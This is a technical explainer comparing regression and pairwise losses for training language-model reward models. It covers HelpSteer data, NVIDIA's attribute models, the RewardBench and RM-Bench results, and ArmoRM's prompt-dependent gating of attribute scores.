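Take two responses to the same prompt and write e1 and e2 for the errors on one attribute, each a prediction minus a rating. Expanding the squares confirms that

e1² + e2² = ½(e1 + e2)² + ½(e1 − e2)².

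The second term depends on e1 − e2, the predicted gap minus the rated gap. By itself, it is the margin mean squared error from the Skywork comparison, with the difference in ratings as its target. The first term depends on the average error, so adding a constant to both predictions changes this term but not the order of the predictions.

Suppose one prompt has responses rated 4 and 3, and another has responses rated 2 and 1. The two prompts have the same pairwise label and the same rated gap. One model predicts 3 and 2 for both prompts. Another predicts 3.5 for both responses to the first prompt and 1.5 for both responses to the second.

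| Predictions | Level term | Difference term | Total error | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) and (3, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | Both |
| (3.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The regression loss is lower for the second model, even though that model is useless for choosing between responses. To lower the level term, a model has to learn why the second prompt's responses score lower, such as the question being harder or resting on a false premise. Learning this doesn't help with best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt.

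This matters more when average ratings differ more between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer's validation data lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, the share is near zero, so a model can learn much less from the level term.

They also measured how learning the level affects ranking accuracy by training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on groups of four HelpSteer responses. One version of the loss used each prompt's correct mean rating, another shuffled the means between prompts, and a third dropped the level term. Dropping the term raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75.3% to 76.1% with the larger model and by the same 0.8 points with the smaller one, so learning the level slightly reduced ranking accuracy.

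With pairs from HelpSteer2, the result was reversed. The larger model ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly with the right means, 66.4% with shuffled means and 65.0% without the level term. Shuffled means carry no information about the prompt, so part of the benefit may come from having any fixed target level, which would keep the scores from drifting during training. These differences are small, though, and retraining with the same configuration changes the order of 15 to 19% of pairs.

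### Comparing scores between prompts

A regression model's score has a fixed meaning. In HelpSteer2's guidelines, a helpfulness of 4 means that the response fully matches the spirit of the request, 2 that it partly misses the user's goal, and 0 that it is useless. A developer who wants to filter training data can keep every response with a predicted helpfulness above 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) recommends regression models for this purpose. The paper's pairwise model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, a range with no obvious threshold for filtering.

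A threshold still needs care because squared error pushes a prediction towards the average for similar responses when the model can't predict the rating well. The average helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is 2.87, so a prediction near 3 can mean that the response is mostly helpful or that the model can't predict its rating well. Predictions also vary less than ratings, so a threshold of 3.8 would reject many responses that people would rate 4.

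To test how useful the level is for filtering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to 1,123 new HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. With the larger model, the responses selected using the correct means were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected without the level term and 0.11 points higher than those selected using shuffled means. The model without the level term was better at ordering responses to the same prompt but worse at choosing among responses to different prompts.

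The same researchers also compared released reward models on this task, using HelpSteer's 0-to-4 ratings of helpfulness. Random selection averaged 2.83, and selection with perfect knowledge of the ratings would have averaged 3.73. Three models with attribute heads averaged about 3.28 to 3.33, and three models trained on pairs averaged about 3.20 to 3.27. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered all six averages, with the largest drop, 0.33 points, in one of the pairwise models.

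So the scores of pairwise models contain useful information about the level, even though the loss doesn't constrain it. That information may come from the backbone, since features that separate good responses from bad ones within a prompt can also separate them across prompts. Regression gives the level a target, but in this test it had only a small advantage over pairwise training.

### Raters and coarse scales

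People use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator rates every response one point lower than a lenient annotator does. If the same person rates both responses to a prompt, the offset shifts both ratings equally and changes only the level term. If each annotator rates one of the responses, the offset changes the difference term and can reverse the apparent order.

HelpSteer was exposed to this problem because a single annotator rated each response independently of the other responses. For HelpSteer2, each annotator rated the two responses one after the other, and at least three annotators rated each response. The researchers also clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Part of this rise comes from discarding ratings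 that disagreed, which raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right. The dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

Better data had a large effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with regression on HelpSteer scored 66.1% on RewardBench, and one trained on HelpSteer2 with the same settings scored 88.8%. The prompts and responses changed as well as the ratings, so we can't attribute all of the gain to agreement between annotators. But the gain is much larger than most differences between losses in the earlier sections.

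A five-point scale also misses some preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those, or about 12% of all pairs. Regression on helpfulness trains the model to score both responses in such a pair equally, while a pairwise loss trains it to score the preferred one higher.

Some of the hidden preferences may be trivial, since the form had no option for a tie between acceptable responses. Annotators also chose the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%), which could reflect a bias towards the response they read last. Across all pairs, the two kinds of label largely agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness.

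### What the named outputs measure

An output called "correctness" predicts the ratings people gave under that heading. Whether it tracks actual correctness depends on the ratings and on which features the model uses to predict them. The table shows how strongly the other ratings correlate with helpfulness and how well HelpSteer2's annotators agreed on each attribute.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
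|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |

Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same variable in HelpSteer2. Few responses in the data are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but wrong, so a model could predict both ratings from one general impression of quality. Annotators may have based both ratings on such an impression too. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) reports that the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness. The five ratings therefore contain much less separate information about quality than five independent ratings would.

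The other attribute names also need caution. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2, so a model has little variation to learn from. The annotation guidelines define complexity mostly by vocabulary and sentence structure, but the model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* describes the complexity output as the intellectual depth needed to write the response. A shallow answer full of jargon could therefore score high. Annotators judge verbosity relative to the prompt, so it isn't simply length, and the rating doesn't distinguish useful detail from repetition.

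NVIDIA argues for the separate verbosity output mainly on the grounds that it keeps length from influencing the helpfulness output. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) claims that regression on several attributes is better than pairwise training at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. The loss only partly supports this claim. With a frozen backbone, each w_k appears in only one of the five squared errors, so adding a verbosity output does not change the helpfulness output. It can affect helpfulness only by changing what the backbone encodes. A clearer representation of length would make it easier for the helpfulness output either to ignore length or to use it.

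Any weaker dependence on length is more likely due to the labels. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness is almost uncorrelated with both verbosity and character count, so a model gains little by using length to predict it. A model trained on the same judgements with a pairwise loss would have the same advantage. The extra outputs don't seem to improve accuracy either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, one on helpfulness alone and one on all five attributes. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model scored 92.4%, a difference of about one standard error.

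An output's correlation with length could greatly overstate how much the output tracks length, so editing the responses is a better test. *RATE* (2024) estimates an attribute's effect in two ways, on several reward models and datasets, including HelpSteer. One compares rewritten versions of the same response, and the other compares responses that have the attribute with responses that lack it. The second method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness.

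### From five outputs to one score

Selecting responses or training on them requires a single number, which NVIDIA computes as a weighted sum of the reward model's outputs, using the same weights for every prompt.

| Attribute | Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

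Verbosity has a negative weight, so if two responses differ only in their verbosity rating, the wordier one scores lower. With the 70B weights, the answer "No" about the song scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. But complexity has a larger positive weight, so a rewrite that raises both ratings by one point raises the score by 0.15. A policy can therefore still gain reward with longer answers if the extra text sounds more expert.

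Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench. Their reported accuracies of 88.8% and 92.0% are therefore partly fitted to the test, though five weights can't overfit 2,985 comparisons by much. The search also makes the negative weight on verbosity hard to interpret. The helpfulness and correctness scores may be too high for long responses, in which case subtracting verbosity corrects them, or RewardBench's rejected responses may be wordier than its preferred ones. When the same team used the 70B model to train language models, they left out complexity and verbosity and kept the other three weights.

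The weights on helpfulness and correctness are also hard to interpret separately, because the two ratings have a correlation of 0.94. If two outputs always gave the same value, only the sum of their weights would affect the score. The drop in the helpfulness weight from 0.65 to 0.30 therefore probably doesn't mean that the larger model's score depends less on helpfulness.

Because the head is linear, the weighted sum collapses into an ordinary reward model. With weights a_k, the score is

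Σ a_k (w_k·h) = (Σ a_k w_k)·h,

which is a projection of h onto a single vector, as in a model trained on pairs. The five outputs let a developer see how much each attribute contributes and change the weights without retraining. They don't make the final score more expressive. A learned gate does, by choosing different weights for different prompts.

### From SteerLM to current models

NVIDIA researchers first used attribute predictions to steer a language model rather than to rank its responses. Their 2023 method, SteerLM, trains a model to predict attributes, uses it to label a collection of responses, and then fine-tunes a language model to write responses that match requested values. The first attribute predictor was a language model, but for HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues replaced it with a regression head, which they found worked better.

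The steering experiments give some indirect evidence about the labels. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, so the verbosity labels capture length. Raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

The HelpSteer researchers added four attributes from the Open Assistant dataset, including humour and toxicity, so their predictor had nine outputs. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward still returns nine numbers to stay compatible with the old code, but the first four are untrained. It led RewardBench in June 2024 with 92.0%. NVIDIA's next leading reward model, released in October 2024, was trained first by regression on helpfulness and then with a pairwise loss.

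Rating regression is still used, often for specialised or experimental models. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decisions, includes a reward model trained on five rated dimensions with the same averaged squared error. The model's validation error of 0.28 means its predictions are typically off by about half a point. The diffusion reward model of September 2026 learns from several datasets that rate different attributes, and a mask leaves out any attribute that nobody rated for a given response. Its overall score is the plain average of the attributes, so each has the same positive weight. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's models from October 2026 are experimental, and the three released attribute models in their comparison all date from 2024.

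## Pairwise and regression losses compared on the same responses

Regression losses require ratings, while pairwise losses require choices between responses, and most datasets contain only one of the two. A released regression model and a released pairwise model therefore usually differ in their training prompts, responses and annotators as well as their loss, and these other differences can matter more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models trained on three older datasets scored at most 60% on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category that pairs good chat responses with better ones. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

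Converting ratings into choices keeps the responses the same, but the converted labels may not match the choices annotators would have made. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of the same responses. The ratings implied a different verdict from the direct comparison in 59.4% of 42,000 cases, and in 58% of 500 cases for human annotators. These figures overstate the conflict, because they count a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. People also disagree with each other within one format. A fourth annotator's direct comparisons agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

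Bansal and colleagues then trained a regression model on GPT-3.5's ratings and a pairwise model on its choices, and used each for best-of-n sampling. When people compared the responses with reference responses, the pairwise model's selections beat the unselected ones by 11.2 points and the regression model's by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the pairwise model's selections led by 4 points and the regression model's by 5. Which model did better therefore depended on how people judged the responses. Because the loss and the labels changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

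### Two kinds of label from the same annotators

NVIDIA designed HelpSteer2-Preference to make the comparison fairer by collecting ratings and choices for the same responses. Annotators first rated both responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

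Three to five annotators labelled most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three preferences that agreed best, averaged them on a scale from −3 to 3 and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even these three were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% with a rounded average of 0, which happens, for example, when two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. This left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training.

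The match isn't exact, because the regression models also trained on responses from the dropped pairs. About a third of the rated responses never appear in the pairwise data.

The two losses also use partly different judgements of the same text, because annotators followed different guidelines for preferences and ratings. When choosing between responses, they had to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to use "slightly better" when the responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. A slight preference is therefore meant to reflect formatting, clarity or brevity. Some of these preferences do not affect the ratings, which helps explain why annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

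### Results at 70 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent. For the last four rows, they started from the helpfulness regression model and then trained it on pairs.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
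| Regression, helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
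| Regression, then scaled, extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best pairwise model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two losses matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

They also trained language models to write out a comparison of the two responses before naming the better one. These models reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a version that named the better response without explanation.

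### Which differences exceed the sampling error

The overall score is the mean of the four category scores. Chat Hard contains only 456 of the 2,985 comparisons but has a quarter of the weight, so it contributes most of the sampling error. For a model near 93%, the standard error is about 0.55 points overall and 1.8 points on Chat Hard. If two models made independent errors, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 points overall and 2.5 on Chat Hard. The actual standard errors of the difference are probably somewhat smaller, because both models are scored on the same comparisons and tend to fail on the same hard ones.

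By this measure, helpfulness regression is too close to the scaled loss (0.3 points apart) and to regression followed by the scaled loss (0.7 points) to tell them apart. Helpfulness regression beats the plain loss by 1.5 points, close to two standard errors. Regression followed by the scaled loss beats the plain loss from scratch by 2.2 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test questions.

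Scores differ more between losses on Chat Hard. The margin model trained from scratch scored 7.0 points below five-attribute regression and 5.7 below helpfulness regression, and both gaps are larger than two standard errors. The plain model scored 3.9 points below helpfulness regression, which could be chance.

The choice of learning rate and checkpoint adds to the uncertainty from sampling error. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Choosing the best of about a dozen results on the test itself inflates all the scores, possibly by different amounts. One pass over the pairs takes only about 53 steps, so chance variation between checkpoints can easily produce a half-point difference.

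The regression models also trained for two passes over their data, while the pairwise models trained for only one because a second pass made them overfit. A regression run took 24 node-hours, compared with 8 for a pairwise run.

### Regression followed by pairwise training

All three pairwise losses scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when training started from the regression model, but only the scaled loss ended above the regression model's score of 93.0%. The margin loss matched that score, and the plain loss ended slightly below it.

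The last row of the table adds ExPO, which extends the change in weights from the regression model to the pairwise model beyond where training stopped. Wang and colleagues searched for the best extrapolation factor in two rounds, the second in steps of 0.01, and chose 1.52. This raised the overall score by 0.4 points to 94.1%, the highest on RewardBench at the time, but the gain is less than one standard error.

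They attribute the gain from the second stage to complementary labels. To test this, they repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, which changed the loss but added no new judgements. Accuracy was 92.9%, essentially the same as before the second stage, compared with 93.7% when they used the collected preferences. If the gain is real, it probably comes from information annotators added when they compared the responses, and the pairwise loss is just a way to use that information.

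In the reverse order, a helpfulness regression model that started from the scaled pairwise model scored 92.2%, compared with 93.0% for one trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairwise scores were a bad starting point because they ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. A response with a score of −30 and a rating of 3 has a squared error of 1,089, so early training would mostly correct the scale.

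The final two-stage model also started on the ratings' 0-to-4 scale, but pairwise training moved its RewardBench scores to between −33.5 and 2.65. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or rejected one. A developer who wants both the extra accuracy and interpretable scores would have to recalibrate the model or keep the regression model as well.

Other ablations changed the data and kept the two-stage method with the scaled loss:

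| Data | Overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Collected preferences, filtered | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Without prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 | 85.3 |
| Pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| With pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly | 92.7 | 84.2 |
| The same, using all annotations for each pair | 92.3 | 82.2 |

Undoing both filters cost 1.4 points, about the same as the difference between helpfulness regression and the plain loss.

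Wang and colleagues also adapted the three pairwise losses to DPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a GPT-4 model, with a correction for response length. Arena Hard does the same on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench scores responses out of 10.

| DPO training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Margin | 41.1 | 52.6 | 8.58 |
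| Scaled | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |
| Plain, on pairs derived from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |

With the same preferences, changing the loss changed the AlpacaEval score by at most 0.7 points, well within its standard error of about 1.7. Changing the labels while keeping the plain loss changed it by 7.8 points. The derived labels also led to longer responses, averaging 1,609 characters compared with 1,502. This is consistent with the instruction to prefer the shorter response when all else is equal, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

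### Forty smaller backbones

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with five-attribute regression on the same NVIDIA data. They used 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Falcon models, and tried ten learning rates for each combination of loss and model. They chose a checkpoint for the pairwise models by its accuracy on validation pairs, and used the same pairs to find the weights for combining the five regression outputs. Neither step used RewardBench, so their selection is cleaner than NVIDIA's.

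Regression scored higher on 37 of the 40 backbones, and its average lead across all 40 was 13.1 points. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy by backbone size, calculated from the individual results.

| Backbone size | Number of backbones | Plain Bradley-Terry | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 60.7 | 77.6 | 16.9 |
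| Over 6 billion | 21 | 64.1 | 80.4 | 16.3 |

These differences are far larger than RewardBench's sampling error. They are also far larger than the 0.9 points between the corresponding NVIDIA models.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrinks as backbones get stronger and could disappear at 70 billion parameters. Their results give this little support. The two strong backbones they mention, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, have differences of 10.4 and 15.8 points, one below the average and one above it. The largest backbone, Falcon3 10B, has the largest difference, 28.2 points. The advantage could still shrink between 10 and 70 billion parameters.

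More likely, many of the pairwise models failed to train properly. RewardBench's Chat category pairs good responses with bad ones, and the regression model built on Falcon3 10B got 95.5% of these comparisons right. The pairwise model on the same backbone got 53.1%, barely better than guessing. Average pairwise accuracy also hardly rose with size, although larger backbones should do better on this task.

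The plain pairwise loss can do better on small backbones than Ahrabian and colleagues found. Their pairwise model, built on Llama 3.2 3B, scored 56.9% overall. Xie and colleagues reached 80.3% with the same loss and a backbone of the same family and size, but they had 80,000 pairs, about twelve times as many. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss.

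The pairwise runs were also short. In batches of 64, one pass over 6,766 pairs takes about 106 steps, while two passes over some 20,000 rated responses take more than 600 if each response counts separately. NVIDIA's regression models had a similar advantage in steps, but its pairwise models still trained well. The 70-billion-parameter backbone may need less training, since the same Llama model scored 84.0% on RewardBench without any reward training when prompted to judge the responses. NVIDIA also selected checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which would have hidden any instability in its pairwise runs.

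Starting the small pairwise models from their regression counterparts would test this explanation well. If the problem is training a new scoring head on few pairs, most of the difference should disappear. At 70 billion parameters, starting this way raised the score of the model trained with the plain loss by 1.2 points.

Both experiments used the same pairs, so the excluded ties can't explain why their results disagree. The ties may help regression slightly in both, but adding them to pairwise training made little difference to RewardBench accuracy in Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiment.

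The amount of information in the labels could matter more. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, while a rating on a five-point scale carries up to 2.3 bits, and each pair of responses has ten ratings. The ratings are strongly correlated, so the real advantage is much smaller than 23 to 1. Still, a weak backbone has more to learn from them than a strong one, which would explain why regression helps more in the small models than at 70 billion parameters. This explanation fits less well with the results below 3 billion, where regression had its smallest advantage.

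The study is good evidence that regression is the safer choice with a small dataset and a small backbone, but weak evidence that a well-trained regression model tracks better features than a well-trained pairwise model.

### Harder benchmarks

NVIDIA has since stopped evaluating reward models on RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives saturation as one reason and, as another, that an answer's format can reveal its label. In the mathematics comparisons, the correct solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that tracks this difference would score well on these comparisons without checking the mathematics.

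The two-stage model that led RewardBench with 94.1% did not keep its lead on RM-Bench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 70.7% for it there, while a newer model trained on the same preferences with only the scaled loss scored 77.3%. The two were about equal on the Easy comparisons (92.2% and 91.0%). On Hard, where the incorrect response is the more elaborate one, the older model scored 48.0% and the newer one 64.5%. The newer model started from Llama 3.3 instead of 3.1, so the regression stage may not be the cause of the older model's lower score.

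In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to repeating the comparison on harder benchmarks. They trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B on prompts and responses from HelpSteer3, one using preferences with a pairwise loss and the other using a yes-or-no label for each response. The label was "yes" if all three annotators rated the response mostly or perfectly helpful and "no" if all three rated it lower. The second model predicts the word "Yes" or "No", and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Like regression, this method scores each response separately, but it is classification rather than regression on a scale.

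JudgeBench, the other benchmark in the table, tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Training | RM-Bench overall | Easy | Normal | Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, pairwise loss | 78.5 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Helpful or not, single responses | 79.9 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |

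The overall scores differ by 1.4 points. The 2.5-point difference on JudgeBench is about one standard error for its 350 comparisons, but the 8-point difference on Hard is several times the sampling error. The model trained on single responses did worse on Easy and better on Hard, so its score depends less on style.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives a different Hard score, 71.9%, for what appears to be the same pairwise model, though the scores in every subject are identical across the two papers. The papers seem to average the difficulty levels differently. In *RLBFF*, the three levels average to the overall score for both models, so the comparison within that paper should be fair.

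The yes-or-no labels may explain the weaker dependence on style. If two responses are both mostly helpful and annotators slightly prefer the better-formatted one, the pairwise model learns to score formatting higher. The other model is trained on "yes" for both and learns nothing about formatting from the pair. Requiring three annotators to agree also removes doubtful labels. Training a pairwise model on pairs derived from the yes-or-no labels would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the loss, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues didn't do this.

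### What accuracy reveals about features

Regression and the scaled loss nearly tie, but their scores could still track quite different things. Two models that each get 93% of RewardBench right could disagree on up to 14% of it, or about 418 comparisons.

Two models from *HelpSteer3-Preference* show how large such differences can be. Both used the same backbone and the scaled loss, but one was trained on English and coding data and the other on multilingual data. On RM-Bench, they scored 84.6% and 84.7% when the correct and incorrect responses were both concise. When only the incorrect response was verbose, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model to 78.3%. A benchmark of only concise responses would not have shown that the English model relied far more on length.

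A difference in accuracy can also reflect whose judgements a model has learned. On Chat Hard, NVIDIA's final model scored 85.7% and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, trained with the plain loss, scored 91.4%. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts with human labels, but NVIDIA's model was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts that GPT-4 had labelled. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so the plain loss's apparent advantage here probably comes from the match between training and test labels.

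## Several attribute scores combined by a learned gate

NVIDIA's attribute models combine their outputs with the same weights for every prompt, which is awkward when a reward model has to judge many kinds of request. Safety should count for a lot in a question about poisons and very little in a request for help with an integral. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed weights with a gate, a small network that outputs different weights for each prompt. They call the model ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model).

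### From 19 ratings to one score

ArmoRM's backbone comes from a reward model that Hanze Dong and colleagues trained from Llama 3 8B with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues froze this backbone and replaced its head with 19 linear outputs, r_i = W_i·h, one for each rated attribute. They ran the backbone over eight rated datasets, saved the final hidden states h, and fitted the 19 vectors W_i by linear regression on a CPU.

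| Dataset | Rated examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
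| Argilla's Capybara and OpenOrca sets | 28,000 | Overall quality, a language model's verdict |

The eighth dataset, a small one for mathematics, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. All ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each response has ratings only for its own dataset's attributes, so the loss skips the others. Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicates such as the two helpfulness attributes separate because people rated HelpSteer's responses, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's.

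The gate takes the frozen backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any of the response. It has three hidden layers and ends in a softmax, which makes the 19 weights g_i positive and makes them add up to 1. Leaving aside a correction for verbosity, the score is

R = Σ g_i(x) r_i,

where x is the prompt.

Suppose helpfulness and safety are the only attributes. Response A scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and response B scores 2 and 4.

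| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Response A gets the higher combined score whenever the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.6. A fixed weighting ranks the same response higher on every prompt where two responses get these scores.

### A scoring direction for each prompt

Substituting r_i = W_i·h into the score gives

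R = Σ g_i(x) (W_i·h) = w(x)·h, with w(x) = Σ g_i(x) W_i.

ArmoRM's gate changes the scoring vector only when the prompt changes, so for any one prompt, ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model with a linear head. Best-of-n sampling therefore ranks all the responses to a prompt along a single vector.

The effective direction w(x) is a weighted average of 19 vectors in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If an edit to the response shifts h by a vector d, and W_i·d is zero for all 19 attributes, the edit cannot change the score, whatever weights the gate assigns. A head trained directly on pairs has no such limit and can use anything in h that predicts the labels. The limit could keep out a shortcut feature unrelated to any of the ratings, but it also excludes useful features that nobody rated.

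The gate's input doesn't include the response, so the gate can't raise the safety weight when only the response introduces a danger. A question about cleaning a bathroom looks harmless and may get a low safety weight, which still applies if an answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

### Positive weights and the verbosity correction

The gap between two responses with attribute scores a_i and b_i is

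R_A − R_B = Σ g_i(x) (a_i − b_i).

If response A scores higher than response B on every attribute, every term in the weighted sum of score differences is positive, so A must win even if the gate is badly trained. This guarantee covers only the predicted scores, however. If the helpfulness output overrates flattery, the total will overrate it too.

Positive weights also make it impossible for the gate to penalise an attribute. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, so any positive combination would tend to favour wordy responses. They therefore correct each score before applying the gate:

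r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_v.

Here r_v is the predicted HelpSteer verbosity, and λ_i is the value that makes the correlation between r_i′ and r_v zero on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and gives no formula for λ_i, so finding it requires a numerical search. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the covariance of r_i and r_v divided by the variance of r_v.

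With the correction, the score becomes

R = Σ g_i(x) r_i − (Σ g_i(x) λ_i) r_v.

The direction still lies in the span of the 19 vectors, but the coefficient on verbosity can be negative, so the direction is no longer a weighted average of them and the original guarantee fails. Suppose A scores 4 on helpfulness, safety and verbosity, while B scores 3 on helpfulness and safety and 1 on verbosity. If λ is 0.5 for both helpfulness and safety, A's corrected scores on them are both 2 and B's are both 2.5. B now wins however the gate divides the weight between helpfulness and safety, even though A originally scored higher on both.

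A weaker guarantee still holds as long as the total coefficient on verbosity isn't positive. A response can't get a lower combined score than another if it is no more verbose and scores higher on all the remaining attributes.

Whether B should win in this example depends on why A scored higher. The raters may have been biased toward longer answers, or A may have earned its rating by being thorough, which also took more words. The correction treats the part of a score that correlates with verbosity as rater bias in both cases.

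Each corrected score could have zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback and still rise with verbosity within most prompts, because the dataset pools responses to many prompts. The combined score can also be correlated with verbosity even if none of the individual scores is, because the gate's weights vary by prompt.

### What the gate learns from pairs

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets with roughly a million pairs, keeping the backbone and the 19 vectors fixed. The loss for a pair is

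L = −log σ(βΔ),

where Δ is the gap between the combined scores and β is a learned number that starts at 100. The ratings lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps are small, and β = 100 turns a gap of 0.02 into 2.

The gradient shows which attributes gain weight. Write δ_i for the chosen response's lead on corrected attribute i, and z_i for the value that the gate feeds into the softmax for that attribute. Differentiating the softmax, a step of gradient descent pushes z_i in proportion to

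σ(−βΔ) · β · g_i (δ_i − Σ g_j δ_j).

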